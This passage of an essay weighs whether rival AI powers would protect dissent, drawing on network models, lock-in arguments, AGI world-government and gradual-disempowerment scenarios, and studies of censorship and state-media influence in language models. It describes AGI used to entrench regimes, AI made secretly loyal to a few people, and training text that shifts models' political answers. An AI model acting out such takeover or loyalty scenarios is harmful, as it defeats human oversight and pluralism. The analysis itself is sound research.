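| David | 60% | 4 of 10 | 23% | 23% |
| Eva | 70% | 5 of 10 | 32% | 70% |

In the fully connected group, nobody's belief is above 50 per cent after this round, so no one tries the new treatment again and the group can't discover that the first results were bad luck. In the ring, Eva's neighbours have no results to report, and she keeps using the new treatment. If she then has six successes out of ten in each of the next two rounds, Ben's belief rises from 23 to 40 and then to 60 per cent, and he joins her.

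With these starting beliefs, the chance that all five give up in the first round is about 5 per cent in the fully connected group and 0.7 per cent in the ring. But news in a ring moves only one person further each round, so a clearly better treatment takes a long time to reach everyone if the ring is large.

Zollman also found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs keep both methods in use, because a few bad results do not change their minds. Either limited information or extreme beliefs could help the group, but when he combined the two, the scientists disagreed indefinitely instead of converging on the truth. He valued diversity that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends, whereas a defender of pluralism may want disagreement to last.

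### How often fewer links help

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated this kind of simulation with a wider range of settings. They found that sparse networks have an advantage only when the problem is hard, which in these models means few scientists, little data per round, and two methods that are nearly equal. On easier problems, well-connected groups are about as likely as sparse ones to find the better method, and they find it sooner.

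The amount of data matters greatly in the example of the five scientists. If Clara, David and Eva had each treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of the fully connected group giving up in the first round would have fallen from about 5 per cent to roughly 1 in 10,000. In a preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues (2016) called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real scientific communities.

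According to lecture slides from ICTS (2025), an Indian research centre, the usual result of these models is that groups settle on the better option more than half the time for nearly all settings, and do better than scientists working alone. So even where a ring beats a complete network, isolation is not necessarily good. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, write that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

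This reply is convincing for a modern clinical trial with thousands of patients, but less so for astronomy in the 1550s. There were few trained astronomers then, their observations were poor, and Copernicus's system predicted planetary positions hardly better than Ptolemy's. Choosing between the two systems was a hard problem in Rosenstock and colleagues' sense, and a few astronomers who had not heard every objection might well have been useful. The models do not apply to disputes over the Trinity or the authority of the pope, because neither side could run a trial whose result the other would accept.

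### Searching for something better

Most research involves improving existing solutions and combining them with other people's work, and researchers can get stuck with a decent solution when a much better one exists. David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) with a hundred simulated problem-solvers, each starting with a random solution to a complex problem. Each copies the best solution among those he is linked to if it beats his own. Otherwise he tries a small change to his own solution and keeps it if it helps.

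Searching for the best solution to a problem is like looking for the highest hill in thick fog. Someone who only walks uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be a low one. If everyone hears at once about the highest hill found so far, they all go there, and nobody is left climbing the others. Lazer and Friedman found that networks that spread information efficiently did better at first but worse in the long run. Moderately connected groups did best over intermediate periods.

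Of the early models, this comes closest to Diamond's middle course, but it applies to contact and only over a certain span of time. Someone who needs an answer next month should connect everybody. Someone who can wait for decades should accept slower communication, at least if no one forgets what they know in the meantime, as the Tasmanians did over thousands of years.

People do not always behave like these simulated searchers. In a later online experiment, groups of people did better in the efficient networks, even on a problem that should have favoured the inefficient ones. People can copy a good solution and keep exploring, but the rule Lazer and Friedman gave their searchers allows little of this.

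### Six students and a virus

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea in a laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students at the University of Montpellier worked at computers in groups of six to combine six ingredients into a cure for an imaginary virus. The most effective cures depended on two intermediate discoveries that the students had to stumble on.

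Everyone in the fully connected groups could always see what the other five had produced, while people in the partly connected groups could see the solutions of only some members. Both kinds of group had six members, so any difference between them should come from the pattern of contact rather than the number of people.

None of the fully connected groups reached the most complex innovations, but ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58 per cent of the members of partly connected groups did. If the experimenters divided the students equally, there were twelve groups of each kind, and at least seven of the partly connected ones must have succeeded. If the two arrangements were equally good, seven successes would all fall in partly connected groups only about once in 440 times, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the experiment was small.

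Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to copying. Students in the fully connected groups learned from whoever was doing best, so their solutions quickly became alike. Subsets of the partly connected groups explored different paths, so they had different discoveries to combine. Complete isolation would presumably have prevented them from combining these discoveries, because one subset's discovery would never have reached another.

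The task was well suited to finding such an effect because the experimenters built a problem with two separate routes that had to meet. A problem with a single route might have rewarded full connection. The students could also see from a score whose cure was better. A reader of Spinoza and Bossuet had no such score, and would have had to decide what success meant before copying "the most successful" theologian.

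Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, argued from a simulation that culture accumulates most at intermediate levels of fragmentation. Contact spreads useful skills and guards against losing them by chance, as the Tasmanians lost bone tools, but it also makes people alike and leaves them with less to combine. Their result comes much closer to Diamond's principle than his own comparison of China, Europe and India does, though it does not establish how many states or letters would have been right for Europe.

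Slow links may preserve some variety while still letting communities share information. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* compares strong links, which transmit information quickly, with weak links, which transmit it slowly. When circumstances change fast enough, a network with only strong links does little better in the long run than choosing at random. The best networks have a large, closely connected core and smaller communities that make their own choices and communicate with the core through weak links.

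### Reach, density and censors

The Republic of Letters was never close to a fully connected group. De la Croix et al. found that by 1793 chains of colleagues linked most active scholars, but such chains can exist even when each scholar has few contacts. They link thirty scholars who all write to one another, and also thirty in a ring, each writing only to two neighbours, where news may need fifteen steps to reach the far side. We therefore need to know how many scholars an idea could eventually reach, and then how soon they all heard it.

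Ideas in Europe seem to have come to travel much further while still moving slowly, since letters took days or weeks and a translation might take decades. These models suggest that this combination favoured variety. An idea could develop in Leiden or Naples before the rest of Europe had an opinion about it, and still spread later. But nobody has measured how quickly opinions converged across the Republic, so this is only a plausible reading. Intermediaries such as Oldenburg also made the network faster than one would expect from the number of links.

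The models are harder to apply to early modern states, because they mostly have no censors, rulers or booksellers. Axelrod's list of possible extensions, on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, includes a mountain range that makes contact between the two sides less likely. He asked how much of an obstacle it would have to be before it shaped the cultural map. A mountain range is an imperfect model of a political border, because it hinders all travellers, whereas a censor chooses what to stop.

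Suppose that in a later round Eva, one of the five scientists, has seven successes out of ten and David has four. If Ben, who starts at 40 per cent, hears both results, his belief in the new treatment rises to 60 per cent and he tries it. If a censor lets him hear only from David, it falls to 23 per cent. In Zollman's model a missing link keeps out good and bad news alike, so a scientist who hears less is merely less informed. Here the censor has blocked only the good news and misled Ben, who would have been better off hearing neither result and staying at 40 per cent.

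After the unlucky first round, Eva is the only person in the ring still using the new treatment, so one intolerant ruler could end its use by censoring her. The treatment would be safer if all five scientists had adopted it under different rulers who decided independently. Isolation protected the idea from early discouragement but leaves it exposed to a single censor, so a dissenter whose idea has survived the early discouragement has good reason to want more connections.

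A survey chapter by Zollman (2025) discusses how social structure, as well as individual psychology, may contribute to harms such as polarisation and group-think. A test of the claim about Europe would need networks in which some links cross borders, rulers can punish people on their own side of the border, and printers profit from what the rulers ban. Without those additions, the models and experiments are evidence about how much contact a community can have before it loses its variety, but not about whether Castellio was safer because Basel and Geneva had different governments.

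## Three views of what several AI powers would preserve

Early modern rulers could burn books and punish authors, but none could decide what all of Europe would believe. Advanced AI might give a future government or company that ability. If several rivals controlled such systems, each might stop the others from using them this way, and Europe's history is one reason to hope they would.

An AI power here means a state, company or alliance that controls the most capable AI systems and can set the terms of their use. A balance between such powers would preserve pluralism only if people could still hear rival views and come to accept them. Value lock-in happens when one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can revise it.

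The philosopher William MacAskill discusses lock-in at length in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person.) By this definition, values lock in globally if powerful actors could once have ended up with many different values, but now all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

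A divided world can still be locked in under this definition. Five powers with five unchangeable creeds would satisfy it, provided that many other creeds had once had a chance.

### How values could become permanent

MacAskill thinks values have kept changing partly because rulers die and cannot choose what their successors will believe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Similarly, Christian Wolff could return to Prussia once a new king took the throne.

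Because an AGI would not have to die, a government could use one to try to preserve its constitution forever. It could train the AGI to have the goal of enforcing the constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. Copies stored in several places would protect the AGI from attack, and the government could periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

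Rulers might also live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. They might choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and eventually those of children. MacAskill points out that such a regime would not need to spy on its citizens, because it would have designed them to support it.

Rulers would not need all of this at the start. They might first secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To use invented numbers, a regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it instead has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length, its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is $0.9^{10}$, about 35 per cent. If the risk of losing power also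 halves with each period, starting at 10 per cent, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

The argument assumes that developers will learn to give an AGI a goal and verify that the AGI keeps it. It also assumes that people in power will want to entrench their values, which plenty of historical evidence supports. One of MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Medieval Europe was politically divided too, so the example is also evidence against relying too much on division.

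### A balance of power

The case for relying on several powers begins with competition, which a single power would lack. MacAskill notes that competition between companies, countries and ideologies is one reason things change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time if no other state competed with it. A dictator without rivals would never have to hear an opposing argument. If several powers hold different values and none can conquer the rest, more than one set of values survives, even if none of the powers believes in tolerance.

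Rivals can also expose each other's misconduct. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. With several, more outsiders have the skill to discover that a project has made its AI secretly loyal to a few people, and a commercial reason to expose it. Because the projects also have to compete for customers, the rest of the world gets better AI sooner and at lower prices, and people outside the projects have more power to pursue their own plans.

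A single project could promise similar benefits, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models and by accepting limits on political lobbying. But Davidson and Hadshar observe that its leaders could go back on such promises, because keeping them would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival. The same argument has long been made about Dutch printers, who had a commercial reason to print dissenting work whether or not they cared about free speech.

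The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that people would compete fiercely to lead an organisation with ultimate power, and that the contest would often favour the ruthless.

Davidson and Hadshar call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, though their best guess is that it would be bad on balance. The projects they compare would mostly answer to one government, as the universities and guilds of a European kingdom answered to one crown, so a dissenter may be better off with one American and one Chinese project than with five American ones.

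A balance of power also has to last. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a short lead could become overwhelming. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It could still choose to share power, but nobody could force it to.

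How likely this is depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on whether the leader needs anything from outsiders. Other countries might threaten war, or withhold equipment needed to make advanced chips, unless the leader shared its model. A private company would probably not get so far, because its own government could take it over. These countries might have only months to form alliances against the leader, whereas Europe's princes had centuries to form them against whoever was strongest.

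If one project does win, *AGI and World Government* recommends that it be run by a coalition of democracies rather than a single country, because the members could resist one that turned authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date set for renegotiating it. The paper also claims that moving from one dictator to a hundred million represented citizens adds far more moral diversity than expanding from there to all eight billion people, since the first step multiplies the number of people by a hundred million and the second by less than a hundred. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of how varied their values are, because a hundred million voters can agree on a great deal, and the majority may still silence a minority.

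### Several powers, each with its own orthodoxy

Mokyr's worry about many small orthodoxies suggests a different problem. If AI powers sealed off their populations, the world could keep a variety of creeds while almost nobody was free to choose between them.

MacAskill describes how a single country could use AGI to lock in its own constitution, even without a world government. If defence became much easier than attack, no rival could overthrow its regime, and its orthodoxy might last as long as the balance of power did. Such a balance protects every regime, including those that suppress dissent.

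Suppose five powers all start out open, and in each generation every open power has a one-in-ten chance of closing for good. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one is still open is 48 per cent. After 50, it is less than 3 per cent. Having several powers delays the point at which all are closed but does not prevent it. Now suppose closed powers also have a one-in-ten chance of reopening in each generation. In the long run, about half of them will be open at any time, and the chance that at least one is open stays at about 97 per cent.

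European states that closed could later reopen. AI might do lasting damage by removing that possibility, even if the number of powers never fell. Links with other countries could help people inside a closed state change it, because those people would know of alternatives and might have support abroad. The links would be much less useful once a regime had designed its citizens to agree with it. Nor could a foreign book persuade citizens who had altered their own minds to make their faith unshakeable. The links therefore have to help people change the state before lock-in is complete.

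A population can also cut itself off from outside information without a censor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which people's beliefs depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most. Unsure whom to trust, they might avoid outside information for fear that it was a sophisticated lie, so foreign arguments could go unread even if everyone had access to them.

Rivalry may even encourage powers to entrench opinion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two elites who take turns ruling a country and can use AI to shift public opinion easily. Each likes a closely divided public because it is easy to move, but the other can move it back just as easily. Each therefore has a reason to push people into "semi-lock" positions that are hard for the rival to overturn. Depending on the details, this may make the public more or less polarised. The model concerns rivals within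 one country, but a government that expected persuasive foreign AI might reason in the same way and harden its citizens' opinions early. Opening a channel between states could then entrench opinion, which it was supposed to prevent.

### When competition does the damage

Both previous arguments treat competition between powers as a protection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could instead take power away from people altogether, even if no AI rebelled.

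Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests at all. One reason is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never lived without it. In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and managers will lose to firms that do not. States face similar pressure, and those that resist it are eventually displaced by those that give in.

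Kant, Jones and North all relied on rulers needing their subjects, so the argument from rivalry has a serious problem if AI removes that need. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. It would also lose little if they left, and its neighbours would gain little by taking them in. Even with many rival states, dissenters could then find none that wanted them.

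Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could sustain such an ideology with few people. They could also produce new versions faster than societies learn to resist them. In a milder outcome, human culture flourishes but hardly influences events. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever though they remain marginal within modern states. This falls short of pluralism, because a view that can never affect anything has little chance of winning adherents.

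Open exchange between AI developers could also make their systems more alike. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it online, and later models learned from what they wrote. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can draw similar behaviour from Llama 3.1, another company's model. The personality spread without anyone agreeing to share it. The harm was slight, and one odd persona is weak evidence about moral or political views, but opinions could spread through training data in the same way.

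Copying an AI model can also do more harm than copying a book like Sarpi's history, which could embarrass a pope, because a stolen model might help someone build a weapon. Davidson and Hadshar accept that several projects may neglect safety to keep up with one another, and that each additional project creates another place to steal a model from. A single project would probably be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. They also expect that some competition would improve safety, since rivals examine each other's systems and want to look responsible.

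*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether such a slow loss of control is plausible. It criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. If people noticed the loss and slowed the technology, or if progress stalled, the process might stop halfway. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that firms that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence governments and public opinion. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

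The harm competition does seems to depend on how dangerous it is to fall behind, and neither extreme looks good for pluralism. If a weaker country can always defend itself, it can keep people in charge of its economy and accept being poorer, so the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is much weaker between states. But the same security lets a closed regime last indefinitely. If falling behind means conquest, a fixed orthodoxy will not last, but neither will any country that puts its values ahead of its power.

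### Six conditions and how to check them

The European evidence suggests six conditions under which several AI powers would be more likely to protect dissent. These conditions come from historical cases and simple models, so they are more like a checklist than a law. The first two most affect whether an idea survives anywhere, and the next three most affect whether it reaches people elsewhere.

As in the survival formula, extra powers add little protection if their decisions are correlated. A shared supplier or a common law could make AI powers decide alike. MacAskill also imagines treaties that AGI would enforce on both sides, perhaps forever. Such a treaty might prevent a war, but if it covered opinions, both powers would censor the same ones.

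Researchers could estimate this correlation. Suppose they test 100 contested opinions, and each of two powers forbids its AI systems to defend 40 of them. If the powers decide independently, both should forbid about 16 of the same opinions. An overlap of 28 means a correlation of 0.5, and an overlap of 40 means a correlation of 1, with both powers forbidding exactly the same opinions. An overlap below 16 would suggest that each power tends to allow what the other forbids. The test should include only opinions, since a common ban on instructions for biological weapons would raise the correlation without harming pluralism.

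**A refuge exists.** Castellio found refuge in Basel and Campanella in Paris. A modern dissenter may need computing power as well as a visa, because if only a weak AI system will help make an argument, that argument could be at a disadvantage against one made with the best systems.

**People share a medium.** Latin let scholars from different countries read one another's work, and machine translation could do the same for far more people, in most languages. But early modern translators often altered what they translated. An AI translator could do so for millions of readers at once, which would let whoever controls it censor what they read.

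**No single power can close the channels.** A government or company that controlled a network, a hosting service or the chip supply might do as much damage as the French detour through Paris did to Neuchâtel's trade. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are one possible way around that control.

**Dissenters have an audience and a reward outside their own country.** Leeuwenhoek and Bayle owed much of their standing to readers abroad. A dissenter today might find paying subscribers, users or an employer there. The audience has to include people, because if AI systems did most of the reading and recommending, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, authors would write what those systems preferred.

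**Communities stay separate enough to differ.** Zollman's models and Derex and Boyd's experiment suggest that a group can share too much too soon. AI systems that learned from the same material, and from each other's output, might do so on a much larger scale. Some delay before the whole world judges a new idea could be useful, though a government may use the same argument to justify a firewall.

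The table gives each condition a counterpart in AI and some signs that an outside observer could look for.

| Condition | Counterpart among AI powers | Sign that it holds | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent authorities | Powers that set their own rules for what AI systems may discuss | One power's systems defend opinions that another's will not | The same opinion disappears from every power's systems within weeks |
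| Refuge | A country that admits dissenters and gives them access to capable AI | People whom one power has punished work openly under another | Every country with advanced AI turns them away or hands them over |
| Shared medium | Accurate translation by systems under different control | Separate translations of a banned text agree | Contested passages vanish or soften |
| Open channels | Networks, hosts and copies with different owners | A blocked text or model returns by another route | A single order stops it everywhere |
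| Audience and reward abroad | Foreign readers, users, buyers and employers | Dissenters earn much of their income or reputation abroad | One government or platform controls all their income |
| Separation | Systems and communities that draw on different material | Answers to contested questions still differ after years of contact | Answers converge although no new evidence has appeared |

The conditions can conflict, because better translation and more open channels make it easier for people to share ideas but harder for communities to stay different. Europe never had to choose between the two, because slow letters and expensive books kept its communities somewhat separate. AI powers would have to preserve some of that separation on purpose, or rely on people's attachment to their own ways of thinking.

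A coalition of democracies that ran the only AGI project might do well on translation, channels and foreign readers, but it would do badly on independence, and an author it silenced would need a refuge outside it. *AGI and World Government* recommends giving countries outside the project a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, mainly to discourage them from stealing the model or attacking. If those countries also had their own capable AI systems, the same assurances might give dissenters a refuge.

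## Whether AI systems from rival powers say different things

A dissenter would gain little from a second country's AI if it gave the same answers as the first country's. Researchers have mostly measured related questions, such as how similar models' answers to everyday requests are, how often models make the same mistakes, and how they treat politics, rather than directly measuring how far rival powers' bans overlap.

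### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description. They put each request 50 times to more than 70 language models, and described 25 of these models in detail. To compare two answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

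The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and whether the models came from the same country made little visible difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with Qwen-Max, which is also Chinese. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. They found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7 for similarity. A score of 0.75 between two countries' models is therefore weak evidence that their answers express the same idea.

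Some of the effect survives this objection. When Jiang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Only 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs expressing different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' study scored that high. Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time by what they compared it to, and 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected most of the answers came from AI.

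The 15 models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, close to the original result, so newer models had evidently not become more varied. But all 15 came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so this test did not repeat the comparison between Chinese and American models.

### Shared mistakes

Two good models should agree on questions with a right answer, so their mistakes are more informative than their correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both guessed wrong at random would choose the same option a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had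 ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

Suppose that two models make the same mistake for a common reason with probability $c$, and otherwise guess separately. Then

$$c + \frac{1-c}{3} = 0.6$$

which gives a $c$ of 0.4. If the same were true of censorship, it would take away much of the protection that extra powers provide. But exam mistakes are only a rough guide to censorship. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will seem to share an error when they are both right.

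Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Rivals that compete to build the best model may therefore make their systems more alike without intending to.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use AI to choose whom to interview. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since an unqualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But if the models all misjudge someone in the same way, applying to another firm won't help, and a dissenter could have the same problem with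 several countries' AI systems.

### Why models resemble one another

Jiang and colleagues did not test what caused the similarity. They suggest that developers in different regions may share data sources, or that models may have learned from text that other models wrote. Developers everywhere draw on the same public web pages, which now contain a great deal of AI output. This is also how the Sydney personality could spread from Microsoft's chatbot to another company's model.

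Similar tuning methods are another likely cause. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it to produce answers that people prefer, often using a second model that predicts people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer in a sample and found that these rating models matched people's judgements less well when people disagreed or when several answers were about equally good. A developer who relies on the predicted ratings may train a model to favour one answer when people would be equally happy with several.

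None of these causes requires a government to forbid anything. An unusual opinion could disappear from every power's AI systems because it was rare in the training text and raters found it odd. Adding another AI power would help only if its developers used different training material or tuned their models differently.

### Differences in political judgement

Models differ more on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable it was to the figure. The first request did not ask for an opinion, so it resembled what an ordinary user might type.

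The researchers compared Chinese companies' models, prompted in Chinese, with American companies' models, prompted in English. The American models' answers were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while the Chinese models' answers were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Answers also differed among models within each country, including among the American models on figures associated with progressive values.

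The language of the question also mattered. Models prompted in Russian were relatively favourable to figures who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. The journal version, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, explains that a model's origin is hard to separate from its language because a developer's location affects its training text, the languages it supports and the rules it must follow. The 19 models date from 2024, and the later tests below use different questions, so it is unclear whether these differences persist.

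### What governments ask for

Some of the differences reflect law. China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release.

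*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes the test. Developers submit 2,000 questions covering several kinds of risk, and the model must handle at least 90 per cent of them acceptably, either by refusing or answering within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. The limit on refusals gives developers some reason to prefer an approved answer to a refusal.

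In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It does not cover models sold to the public, though a company might prefer to tune one model for both markets.

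The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including foreseeable harm to public security and fundamental rights. It does not list political opinions that a model must express or avoid.

For now, these demands differ enough that the three powers are unlikely to suppress the same political opinions. Only the Chinese rules require loyalty to a named doctrine. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral or as a risk to society, and Buyl and colleagues suspect that true ideological neutrality is impossible. An official who disliked an opinion could use either standard against it.

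### Refusals and official answers in Chinese models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, repeating each question in 100 conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

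The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The ChatGLM version, which refused least among the Chinese models, also predated the Interim Measures. Pan and Xu stress that their evidence does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) adds another reason for care, since it found that France's Mistral, like Qwen and Russia's YandexGPT, often refused in its own words to discuss political figures, and that some refusals happened because a model lacked information about the person.

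Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with a stronger design, changing only the country in each request. Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or imaginary. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise people than requests to help express an opinion, even when the organising was for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This resembles censorship on Chinese social media, which has tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring people together.

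A model that refuses to help people protest in its own country but will help them protest abroad is useful to foreign dissenters. If each power's systems did this, every government's critics could get help from a rival's AI, much as Campanella got shelter from France, which wanted to embarrass Spain.

The CEIAS experiment makes this less likely for Chinese models. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and separately about Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. Some answers shifted from the country in the question to reciting Chinese policy. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The table shows how often content about China replaced much or all of the answer.

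| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, in English | Ten most sensitive topics, in Mandarin | All questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

Across all topics, this happened in 551 of the 5,760 English answers, or just under 10 per cent, and questions about food or geography rarely led to it unless they concerned Taiwan. The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues looked at whether a model declined a request, whereas CEIAS looked at what it wrote. A model can accept a question about Estonian human rights and still give no useful answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images. Reframing is harder to get around than refusal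 because a user who gets an answer may not realise that another model would give a different one.

The CEIAS figures call for some caution because an AI model scored the answers, each question ran only once in each language, and the service that supplied the models may have added its own instructions. The experiment also had no American or European models for comparison. Still, the differences between the four models are large. A Mandarin speaker asking about another country's opposition parties would probably get a much better answer from Qwen than from Kimi, but could not rely on any of the four for a question about Taiwan. Competition between companies within China seems to produce some variety, except on the subjects the state cares about most.

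### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence foreign models that it does not regulate, because they learn from text that it controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training AI. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. This was 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most readers and developers would not have recognised the source.

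To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an American open-weight model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and so did ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on ten times as many scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China was an autocracy changed from yes to no.

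Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts about Chinese politics, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. With an AI judge, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The researchers then examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

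Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have another explanation. For example, Chinese writers might praise their country without prompting from the state. The training experiment is the best evidence that state media can have this effect, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The team reports that the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English prompts, and on the 37 countries also held for the newest models when the article came out in May 2026.

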